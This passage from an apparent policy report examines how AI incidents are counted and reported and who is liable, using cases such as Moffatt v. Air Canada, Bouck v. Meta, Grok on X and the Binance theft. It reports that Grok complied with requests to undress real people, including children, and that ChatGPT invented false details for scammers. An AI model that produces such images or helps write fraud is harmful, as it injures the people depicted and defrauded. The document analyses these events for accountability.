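The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the same robocall. *AI-Generated Deepfake Robocall Targets New Hampshire Voters, Raising Election Security Fears* (2024) covers the call, which reached up to 25,000 voters. *AI-Generated Biden Robocalls Lead to Voter Suppression Charges* (2024) covers the indictment, and *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls impersonating Biden to suppress voters* (2025) covers the trial. The monitor classifies all three as AI incidents. The AI Incident Database treats the indictment as a response to the original event, so it counts one incident where the monitor counts three. Only the trial entry was made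 after the monitor changed its method in November 2024, which suggests that the newer software still splits long-running cases.

The disagreement over the Hong Kong fraud is different. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 634*, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after fraudsters used a deepfake to impersonate the firm's chief financial officer on a video call. The database groups 30 reports under this one incident, including HuffPost's *Company Loses Millions After Employee Duped By Video Call Deepfakes* (2024).

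The OECD's entry for the same fraud contains eight articles, most about deepfakes in general. The software's notes mention the Hong Kong transfer for only one article. Four articles are labelled as incidents, two as hazards and two as background information. One of the background articles concerns tools that *detect* AI-generated images. The whole entry is classed as an incident because that is the most common label, but it doesn't describe a single event, although its title implies that it does. The entry dates from May 2024, before the OECD adopted its current method, and the OECD is still reclassifying older entries.

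### What happens to the counts

A ranking of developers by number of incidents partly reflects how much outsiders know about each one, and it would penalise disclosure if it didn't account for this. A database can name OpenAI in a Wrong Number record because OpenAI read its logs and published what it found. The companies behind the cloned voice in the Fideuram case and the Carney deepfake remain unnamed, so those incidents don't count towards any company's total.

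Researchers can at least show how much the missing names matter. Suppose 100 scam records each involve one developer, and 20 list company X, 30 list other companies and 50 list no developer. Company X accounts for 40% of the incidents with a named developer. Its share of all 100 could be anywhere from 20%, if it was responsible for none of the unnamed cases, to 70%, if it was responsible for all of them. Publishing that range takes one line and helps keep readers from taking 40% as company X's share of all the incidents.

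Platform counts have a different weakness. The implicated-systems field records that a platform was involved but not how. WhatsApp carried the fraudulent request in the Fideuram case. In a Hong Kong case, scammers took over the WhatsApp account of a man's father and used it to send the son voice messages in a close imitation of the father's voice. The son lost more than HK$10 million. WhatsApp is also tagged in an incident in which spyware reached journalists and aid workers through a flaw in the app, and in a failed scam in which criminals set up an account with the photograph of an advertising company's chief executive. Each incident adds one to WhatsApp's total, though they call for quite different remedies. A short label for each system's role, such as "wrote", "carried" or "took payment", would let researchers separate them.

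Totals may also change without any new incidents, because editors merge two tags or replace an old label with a new one. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown deepfake technology developer* page comes from a period when editors used tags that version 2 discourages, and newer records use "deepfake technology developers" for much the same role. Editors don't have to fill in the implicated-systems field when they revise an old incident for another reason, so an apparent rise in incidents involving messaging apps could come partly from better tagging of recent ones. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

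Adding up tags inflates the totals further. Incident 1588 has six developer tags, including three that name classes of developer and separate tags for Google and Google DeepMind, so adding up the incidents for each developer would count it six times. Some tags are also in the wrong field. One investment scam has "deepfake technology" as its developer, and a romance scam has "deepfake technology developers" as an implicated system. A search limited to the correct field would miss both.

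Dates need the same care. The Myanmar incident is dated 29 June 2026, when the Associated Press published its investigation, because nobody had disclosed when the trafficking took place. Wrong Number would get the date of OpenAI's case study for a similar reason. A graph of scams by month would then peak whenever a company or newspaper published a large investigation.

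## Decide how far along the chain liability reaches

An entry in an incident database doesn't compensate the victim, who needs a defendant for that. Courts can usually find one without deciding what the AI system was. They ask what the product was, who made each component, who controlled the product and sometimes who wrote the harmful words. The answers can make companies that run no AI liable and exclude the company that made the model.

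### Products, components and control in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable even if it wasn't careless, so an injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers software whether or not it makes inferences, so a small program that releases a deposit because the deposit's fraud score is below 80 is as much a product as the model that produced the score.

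A component can be a physical part, a piece of software or a related service, which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. The manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, including any it built in or agreed that someone else could add. If the maker of a smart television presents a video app as part of the set, it can be liable for faults in the app, even if the buyer has to download it from another company. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates, so it usually can't escape liability by showing that a software fault appeared after the sale.

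But a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it possible or failing to forbid it. Suppose a firm's bot answers customers through WhatsApp. Meta wouldn't be liable for the bot's faults just because WhatsApp lets businesses connect bots. WhatsApp might, however, count as a component of the firm's bot, since the firm chose to build on it and the bot can't work without it. The firm could reply that WhatsApp resembles internet access, which the directive excludes because no manufacturer controls it. An investigator applying the AI Act would list the bot and WhatsApp as separate links either way.

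When an app runs on another company's model, the app's maker is the manufacturer of the product and the model's supplier is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the victim can claim full compensation from either company. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. The supplier would rely on that defence in a case like AlienChat's, where the developers rewrote the system prompt. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

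Liability can also move to someone who joined the chain later. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A person who releases a free model outside any commercial activity isn't liable for it, but a company that builds the model into a commercial app is liable for the model's defects as well as its own.

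Online platforms are liable under the directive when they act as a manufacturer, importer or distributor. A marketplace that only connects traders and consumers can also be liable, but only if the way it presents the sale would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplies the product. Even then, it is not liable if it names a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request. WhatsApp, Telegram and TikTok sold nothing to the targets of Wrong Number, so this rule doesn't apply to them.

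### Losses and proof under the directive

The directive offers little to most scam victims, because it covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such damage. A French target of Wrong Number couldn't recover her deposit under the directive even if she proved that ChatGPT was defective. If the fraud caused medically certified depression, she could claim for therapy and lost earnings, but still not for the deposit, because the illness didn't cause that loss.

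She could claim even though she had never used ChatGPT, because any injured person can. But she would have trouble proving a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals limit such use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and fraud isn't lawful. Information also isn't a product, so a persuasive translation can't itself be the defect. Her best argument would be that ChatGPT lacked a safeguard that people could expect. If she succeeded, the scammers' part in the harm wouldn't reduce OpenAI's liability, just as a manufacturer stays fully liable when a hacker exploits a weakness in its product.

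Victims seldom have the evidence they need, so the directive shifts some of the burden to the company. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, including of documents the company would have to compile. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal connection is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

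Missing logs can count against a company, because the European Parliament and Council treat the failure to equip a product with legally required logging functions as a breach of safety rules. For high-risk AI systems, this will matter only once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

The directive covers only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, until a substantial modification turns it into a new product. Where no safety rule defines "substantial", an update qualifies only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and changes or increases the hazard. Replacing the chatbot's model might meet that test, but most routine updates wouldn't.

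Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and a victim generally can't sue a private company on an EU directive alone. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. States generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but the drafts already differ. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain.

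In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which can cover lost money where national law allows it. The directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had influenced an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The proposal used the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so if it had passed, whether a link in the chain was AI would have mattered far more in European damages claims than it does now.

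### An airline's website and a chatbot app

Rivers (2024) decided a small claim, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, without needing to know much about the technology. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Under the policy on another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, passengers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused the refund.

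Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. Rivers awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

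Air Canada didn't tell the small-claims tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision would have been the same for a scripted bot or a language model. The ruling doesn't bind courts, but its reasoning fits any company that presents an assistant as part of its own service. The ruling leaves open whether the company could recover what it paid from the chatbot's supplier.

Warnings may help a defendant more when the claim is about a chatbot's general statements rather than a company's own terms. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, a May 2025 ruling in Georgia over false statements ChatGPT had generated. The court decided for OpenAI because the company's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and its efforts to reduce false statements showed it hadn't been negligent. A manufacturer in the EU couldn't rely on disclaimers in the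 same way, because under the new directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerns the death of Sewell Setzer III. He began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, when he was 14, and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so the court took her allegations as true and decided only whether they could support a claim.

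The court treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The directive makes nearly the same distinction by excluding information. Garcia complained about what the characters had said, but also that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. This reasoning is generous to claimants, since a lawyer could link almost any harmful output to some design choice.

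Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. The app's use of technology similar to Google's language model LaMDA wouldn't have been enough, because Google had made that technology public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and had supplied specialised computing hardware that the product could not have existed without. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with a carmaker, which did not count as substantial participation.

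The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA supported the allegation of knowledge. On substantial help, the court distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, because ISIS had used social networks on the same terms as everybody else, while Google had tailored its cloud services to the app maker's needs. A cloud company can therefore be a defendant even though few people would call its servers the AI system.

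These allegations never went to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the settlement in principle covered several families' lawsuits, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The order is still a useful guide to which claims can get past the first stage, but it isn't a finding that the app was defective.

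### When the platform's own model writes the text

In the United States, a platform that carries a harmful message can usually rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection does not apply if the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. For most of the law's history, platforms could avoid this exception fairly easily because they displayed what users had written. Generative AI makes that much harder because the platform may now supply some of the words.

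*Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 California case, involved a chain much like Wrong Number. Scammers advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, according to *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that reproduces much of the ruling. People who clicked went to a WhatsApp group, where the scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company that became nearly worthless. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites and illustrates ads with generative AI. The plaintiffs counted at least 86 variations of ads featuring one well-known Bank of America strategist.

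In March the judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told the tool that he wanted an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool added lines about escaping "paycheck to paycheck" life with a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have written this without the user's idea, but held that the language was Meta's creation.

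On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's software had shown fraudulent advertisements to more people, but he held that Section 230 protects such amplification when the scammers alone wrote the content. Two victims of similar share scams could therefore get different rulings depending on whether a Meta tool wrote part of the advertisement or only chose who saw it.

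The plaintiffs' success in *Bouck* ended in June, when Seeborg dismissed the case (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the claim was in substance about misleading people into buying securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Another judge in the same court dismissed two similar WhatsApp share scam cases in July for the same reason. That obstacle is specific to securities, and a "handling fee" for liking TikTok videos isn't a purchase of shares. A Wrong Number victim who found AI-written advertisements in the chain could therefore use the March reasoning without being blocked by the federal statute.

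Commentators disagree about how far the March reasoning extends. AI companies may argue that a chatbot merely remixes its training data, all of which others provided. A writer in the Daily Journal responds that this defense should fail when the false claim didn't exist before the chatbot produced it, and adds, following the law professor Eugene Volokh, that people also make sentences out of words they have met before. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* accepts that generative AI will often fall outside the protection but opposes a blanket exclusion, because the answer depends on the user's input and the developer's safeguards. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that a California court kept the protection for X when the company used generative AI to moderate posts rather than write them.

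In the ChatGPT logs in Wrong Number, the model translated a scammer's Chinese sentence into Spanish. Any lie in it came from the scammer, so OpenAI would have a good argument that somebody else provided the information. But the model also invented the group chat about earnings, adding false details that nobody had typed. A court following *Bouck* would probably treat those details as OpenAI's own content.

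Section 230 has also become a weaker shield against the cost of a lawsuit. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on appeals by Meta and TikTok in litigation that includes thousands of suits. The opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026), as published on FindLaw, describes Section 230 as a defence to liability and not immunity from suit, so the companies couldn't appeal before the case ended. The digital rights group EFF objects that in 2008 the full court had said the law protects websites from costly legal battles as well as from liability. A victim whose case survives the first stage is now more likely to reach the exchange of evidence, when they can request the logs.

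The EU's Digital Services Act protects platforms more conditionally. A provider that stores users' content isn't liable for it if the provider doesn't know the content is illegal, or acts quickly once it finds out. A provider that only transmits messages has broader protection, which suits private chats on WhatsApp and Telegram. Both rules apply to information that comes from users. If a platform's own model adds a false promise to an advertisement, the better reading is that the protection doesn't cover the promise, because it didn't come from the user. Even then, the victim would need a separate legal basis for her claim, because the act doesn't create a right to compensation for the fraud.

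### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Air Canada's position, which Rivers read as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, comes close to the argument the law forbids. AB 316 is one of the few liability rules that depend on a definition of AI, and its definition resembles the OECD's.

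The law doesn't decide who pays. If a photo-storage company's AI agent deletes a customer's pictures, neither the company nor the agent's developer can defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to delete them. The company can still argue that the developer sold it a faulty tool, and the developer can argue that the company gave the agent a permission it didn't need. Both can also contest causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

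A federal ruling on hacking law left a similar gap. As Techdirt explained in August 2026, the appeals court for the western states held that a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer, but it can be hard to tell which person.

Claimants sometimes cite an AI's statements about itself as evidence. The activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google in Delaware, alleges that the company deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge declined in July to rule out, before any evidence, that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". That decision left the question open. An investigator shouldn't put much weight on a chatbot's statements about its own design, because a model can produce a fluent account whether or not it is true. The claim therefore stays "suspected" until training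 records or internal documents support it.

### Whom the victims of Wrong Number could sue

The table follows the chain from the start of the scam and assumes a claim for lost money. Most entries describe general fault or fraud rules, whose details vary by country.

| Link | Possible defendant | What the victim would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam operators | The people who ran the centre | A deliberate lie, reliance on it and a loss | Finding them and their money |
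| Model and ChatGPT | OpenAI | Either a duty to strangers, carelessness and causation, or actual knowledge of the fraud and substantial help | The requests looked harmless |
| SMS | Mobile networks | Fault beyond carrying the message | Legal protection for transmission |
| WhatsApp and Telegram | Meta and Telegram | That the service helped to create the lie or broke a duty of its own | Section 230 or the Digital Services Act |
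| TikTok | TikTok | That its own tools wrote something false | It only displayed videos, and *Suddeth* protects amplification |
| Cryptocurrency payment | The payment service | A breach of payment rules, or help given with knowledge of the fraud | The victim approved the payment, and nobody has named the service |

The victim isn't a defendant, but her own carelessness could reduce what she recovers.

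The claim against OpenAI would depend largely on what the company knew and what it owed to someone who wasn't its customer. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a pending case that raises the same questions, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the response to another of its defences, the constitutional protection of speech. A ruling that OpenAI owes a duty to people whom a user attacks would also help scam victims, but they would still have to show that the company should have recognised a polite translation as dangerous.

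*Bouck* suggests one way to prove knowledge. Seeborg thought the share advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent once they had passed its review. Meta replied that software did most of the reviewing, and Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software. The pay that Wrong Number offered for TikTok likes was just as absurd. But Meta reviewed advertisements before publishing them, while OpenAI answered a private request and published nothing. Goldman also criticises the ruling for dealing only superficially with when a machine "knows" something. A court that considered that question more carefully might require evidence that a person at the company had seen the messages.

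The payment service is often the most promising defendant, even though its software may not be AI. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody used AI. But the scheme doesn't cover cryptocurrency transfers, so victims persuaded to pay that way lose the easiest route to a refund.

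The losses are large enough for each company to resist paying them. Reported US losses from frauds that started on social media came to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in American Banker. The publication describes the dispute over Meta's liability as a fight over whether the platform, the bank or the victim absorbs the loss.

### Whether a report counts against the company that files it

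If reporting and liability used the same boundary, a company would classify each link in the chain only once. Victims could learn from an incident report whom to sue. A company would also find it harder to tell a regulator that a component is part of its system and then tell a court that it is somebody else's product. Lawmakers have already joined the two boundaries in places. For example, the Product Liability Directive treats a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

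A shared boundary for reporting and liability would handle some links in the chain badly. A payment service can owe a refund without running any AI, and OpenAI can owe a report without having been at fault. A provider may also have only days to report, while courts take years to assign blame. Most importantly, a company will report less if it expects its report to be used against it.

Suppose, for example, that filing a report raises the chance of losing a €1 million claim from 2% to 5%. The report then costs the company an average of €30,000, plus staff time. Where reporting is compulsory, a penalty for not reporting can outweigh that cost. Where it is voluntary, as it was for both companies' accounts of Wrong Number, nothing does.

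Reporting rules deal unevenly with the fear that a report will be used against whoever files it. The European Commission's arrangements for general-purpose models state that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, contains no such statement. American medical-device rules provide that a report isn't an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event. California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, so newspapers can't get them that way, but the reports might still be used in court.

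A statement that a report isn't an admission doesn't remove all the risk, because the report can still prove what a company knew and when. A claimant needs to show knowledge to prove aiding and abetting, and knowledge can also end a platform's protection under the Digital Services Act. In *Garcia*, Google's internal research on the dangers of its own model made the allegation of knowledge plausible. A company lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to put such dangers in writing.

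That conclusion goes too far. The Florida court also cited decisions holding that banks that overlooked warning signs on a customer's account didn't have actual knowledge of the fraud. By the same reasoning, a public report that scammers use ChatGPT wouldn't prove that OpenAI knew about a particular scammer next year. OpenAI's logs exist whether or not it reports, and under the new directive a European court can order the company to disclose them and presume a defect if it refuses. A later fix also carries little risk, because supplying an update isn't enough to make the earlier version defective. Courts consider recalls and other safety measures as evidence, but these don't create a presumption of defect.

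*Moffatt* shows which words do cause trouble. Before the case began, an Air Canada employee emailed Moffatt to concede that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the tribunal recorded this in its account of the evidence. Rivers didn't need the email to find against the airline, since the chatbot's answer and the contradictory web page were enough. But calling the words misleading concedes part of the legal test, while "the chatbot on our website gave this answer on this date" only describes a link in the chain. Companies can safely give regulators many more of these factual descriptions than their lawyers may expect.

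Reporting rules could encourage this by protecting the report but not the underlying evidence. Under American law, the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports can't be used in civil suits for damages, but its investigators' factual findings can. An equivalent rule for AI incidents would keep a company's report out of a victim's lawsuit but let the victim obtain the logs, prompts and update records behind it.

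But she may never learn that there is anything to ask for. Even the directive's disclosure rules help only a claimant who can already present a plausible case, and a Wrong Number victim would see no sign that ChatGPT had written the text message. Authorities that keep reports confidential should therefore notify identifiable victims, or publish enough about each incident for victims to recognise their own case. The notice would need to give the dates and name the links in the chain, but it wouldn't have to say that any link was at fault.

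## Three further incidents taken through every step

In Wrong Number, outsiders used one company's AI, and other companies' services carried the messages. The AI can also belong to the platform that publishes the harmful content, to the victim, or to a developer that is still testing it. Each of the next three incidents is one of these cases.

### Grok on X: the AI belongs to the platform

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children, and Grok complied. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

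Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the EU followed on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether it sent them the required special risk assessment beforehand.

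Both cases were still open in the latest public accounts. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the Commission's decision as pending. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, limits the British case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from pornography without making a finding, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. Ofcom was still examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law.

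**The chain.** The links are the user who makes the request, the models behind Grok, the Grok account that replies, X's hosting of the reply, X's recommendation software and the person in the photograph, who may never have used X. An investigator should record companies as well as brands here. EUbusiness describes Grok as a tool that X's provider developed and has deployed on the platform since 2024, while Ofcom names X Internet Unlimited Company as the provider of X and xAI as the provider of the standalone Grok service.

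X has said it introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. That comes close to admitting that the account had been creating them, so the general practice can be marked "admitted". Each image still needs its own evidence, because someone could have made it with another tool and posted it on X.

The list should also include conditions that the companies could have changed. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. One of X's risk reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

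**Definitions and doubtful links.** Grok is plainly an AI system under the EU AI Act, and X's recommender is another. It is less clear whether Grok counts as part of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires X to assess the risks of its own service. None of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle finds that Grok comes in three variants and argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X or a "related system".

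Vergnolle has the better argument for the Grok account, because the account posts its answers among X's other content and X's corporate group decides how it behaves. Leaving it out would also mean that nobody had to assess it. X could reply that Grok is a separate service because people also use it without X, much as Airbnb's listings were separate from the rooms. The standalone app is harder to include, and there her argument depends on how widely the Commission reads "related system".

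British law draws the line at sharing. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another on the service, if the chatbot searched the web to make them, or if they are pornographic. The same picture can therefore fall on either side:

| How the image came about | What Ofcom can do |
|---|---|
| The Grok account on X makes it, and other users can see it | Enforce X's duties on illegal content |
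| Standalone Grok makes it for one user, without searching the web | Nothing about its creation, though a service that publishes pornography must check ages |
| A user posts an image from standalone Grok on X | Enforce X's duties over the post, but not over the making of the image |

Two other British rules make no such distinction. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, whichever version of Grok the offender uses.

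**The tie to the harm.** Without Grok, these images would not exist. The right comparison is again with no AI at all, so it doesn't matter that other "nudification" apps could have made similar ones. A skilled person with photo-editing software could have made a few, but not thousands within weeks.

**Reports.** Grok wasn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 of the AI Act would not have applied even if it had been in force. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, fits better because large-scale interference with fundamental rights is one of the listed harms. Whether it applied depends on which model did the work. If one model read the request and another altered the photograph, the image model could fall below the threshold for systemic risk while the language model exceeded it.

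xAI might also argue that there was no "incident", because Grok did what users asked. Vergnolle says that Grok's guardrails were removed or never built, so the Commission's narrow reading of that word would reward the company for their absence. California's SB 53 required nothing, since nobody reports deaths, serious physical injuries or a billion-dollar loss.

**The record.** The AI Incident Database collects allegations, so its editors don't have to wait for either regulator. They would list xAI as the developer. The deployers would include the users who made the requests and X, because it built Grok into its service. X's role is larger than Meta's in the Fideuram case, where WhatsApp only carried a message. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe victims by the narrowest accurate class and to add names only when useful and appropriate, which matters when the victims are children.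 Editors could also list "privacy" as a harmed interest. CSET would probably answer yes to all four of its elements, because the system itself produced the harmful output.

**Liability.** The EU's new product liability directive doesn't cover events this old. If it did, a woman whose image Grok had altered could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for the invasion of privacy by itself. In the United States, X would struggle to rely on Section 230, since its owner's model created the image. Vergnolle cites a complaint that accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". Like the claims in *Garcia*, it concerns the design of the product.

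The European Union has since banned such systems, in the same July 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so an employer who uses a poorly protected image tool for ordinary advertising does not. The recitals suggest that a provider who keeps control of the system, for instance through a platform or web interface, may have to follow up and report misuse.

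The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) notes, so it doesn't apply to the original images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban or should have enforced its existing rules. Enforcing the DSA might have been enough for Grok on X. But a small nudification app that isn't part of a large platform doesn't have to assess systemic risks, and only the ban deals with it directly.

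### Binance: the AI belongs to the victim

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own incident report, which allows an investigator to fill in most of the chain:

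| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a tampered developer tool. Binance replaces his computer and credentials, but the attackers have already learned who his colleagues are. | None reported |
| September onwards | A second engineer, who is looking for work, has several interviews with a company that doesn't exist. Its "coding test" contains malware. | Unknown |
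| 20 October | The attackers use his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. | Admitted by Binance |
| 29 October | With stolen credentials, the attackers empty five wallets of 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, then take other currencies. | None reported |

In an interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal says the only new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI. The attackers' other steps did not need AI.

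The table supports him on the main point. The only AI that Binance reports is its own, and it appears at a single stage. The fake interview was an old trick too, since a bogus job offer to an engineer led to the theft of about $600 million from the Ronin network in 2022. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) gives the cause in its headline as "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software from loose instructions. That is too strong, because two engineers' computers were infected before the AI tool was involved.

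But a step that needs no AI may still have used some. The recruiter's messages could have come from a language model, and the supposed chief executive on the video call could have had a synthetic face. Binance's logs might show neither. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports a speech in which Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said AI helps attackers. He was speaking about the whole industry, so his remark isn't evidence about this interview, and as a founder he has some reason to present the attackers as formidable. So the entry for the interviews should be "unknown", and Segal's view holds only for what the victim could see.

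None of the reporting rules depends on novelty. An investigator needs to establish whether the thieves could have stolen the money without the tool. If the tool only helped them find their way around a network that the engineer's computer could already reach, they would probably have taken the same money a little later, and the AI made no real difference. If the tool had permission to act on other developers' systems and the engineer did not, it gave the thieves access that they lacked, and the theft depended on it. Atherton and McGregor include "delegated authority" in their causal question, which covers this second case. To determine which case applies, an investigator needs the tool's permissions and its log for 20 October.

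A tool built on a language model would meet the EU's definition of an AI system, and Binance would be its deployer. If the company had the tool developed and put it into service under its own name, even if only for its staff, it would also be the provider. An internal tool for engineers isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 73 wouldn't require a report.

If the underlying model posed systemic risk and contributed to the theft, Article 55 could require its provider to report serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider might not know about the theft until Binance told it. Any Binance company that holds an EU licence for crypto services would have to report a major computer incident under DORA, whether or not AI played a part.

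The Binance theft is the only one of the four incidents with a known loss above California's $1 billion threshold. To be reportable under SB 53, an incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of a few listed things. The closest match is a cyberattack or theft that the model carried out without meaningful human oversight. According to the published account, people directed this theft throughout, so a report was probably not required.

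In the AI Incident Database, Binance would be both a deployer and a harmed party. Being harmed wouldn't exclude it from the deployer field, because that field describes a role and doesn't assign fault. The thieves would also be deployers, not developers, because they intentionally used the tool. CSET's annotators could answer "maybe", because nine days and a set of stolen credentials separate the AI tool from the loss.

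Product liability law is of little use here. Only a natural person can claim under the EU directive, so Binance couldn't use it against the tool's supplier and would have to rely on its contract. Binance has promised to cover all its customers' losses, which leaves them with little to claim. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, roughly 45%, had been frozen or intercepted.

### Hugging Face: the AI is many agents

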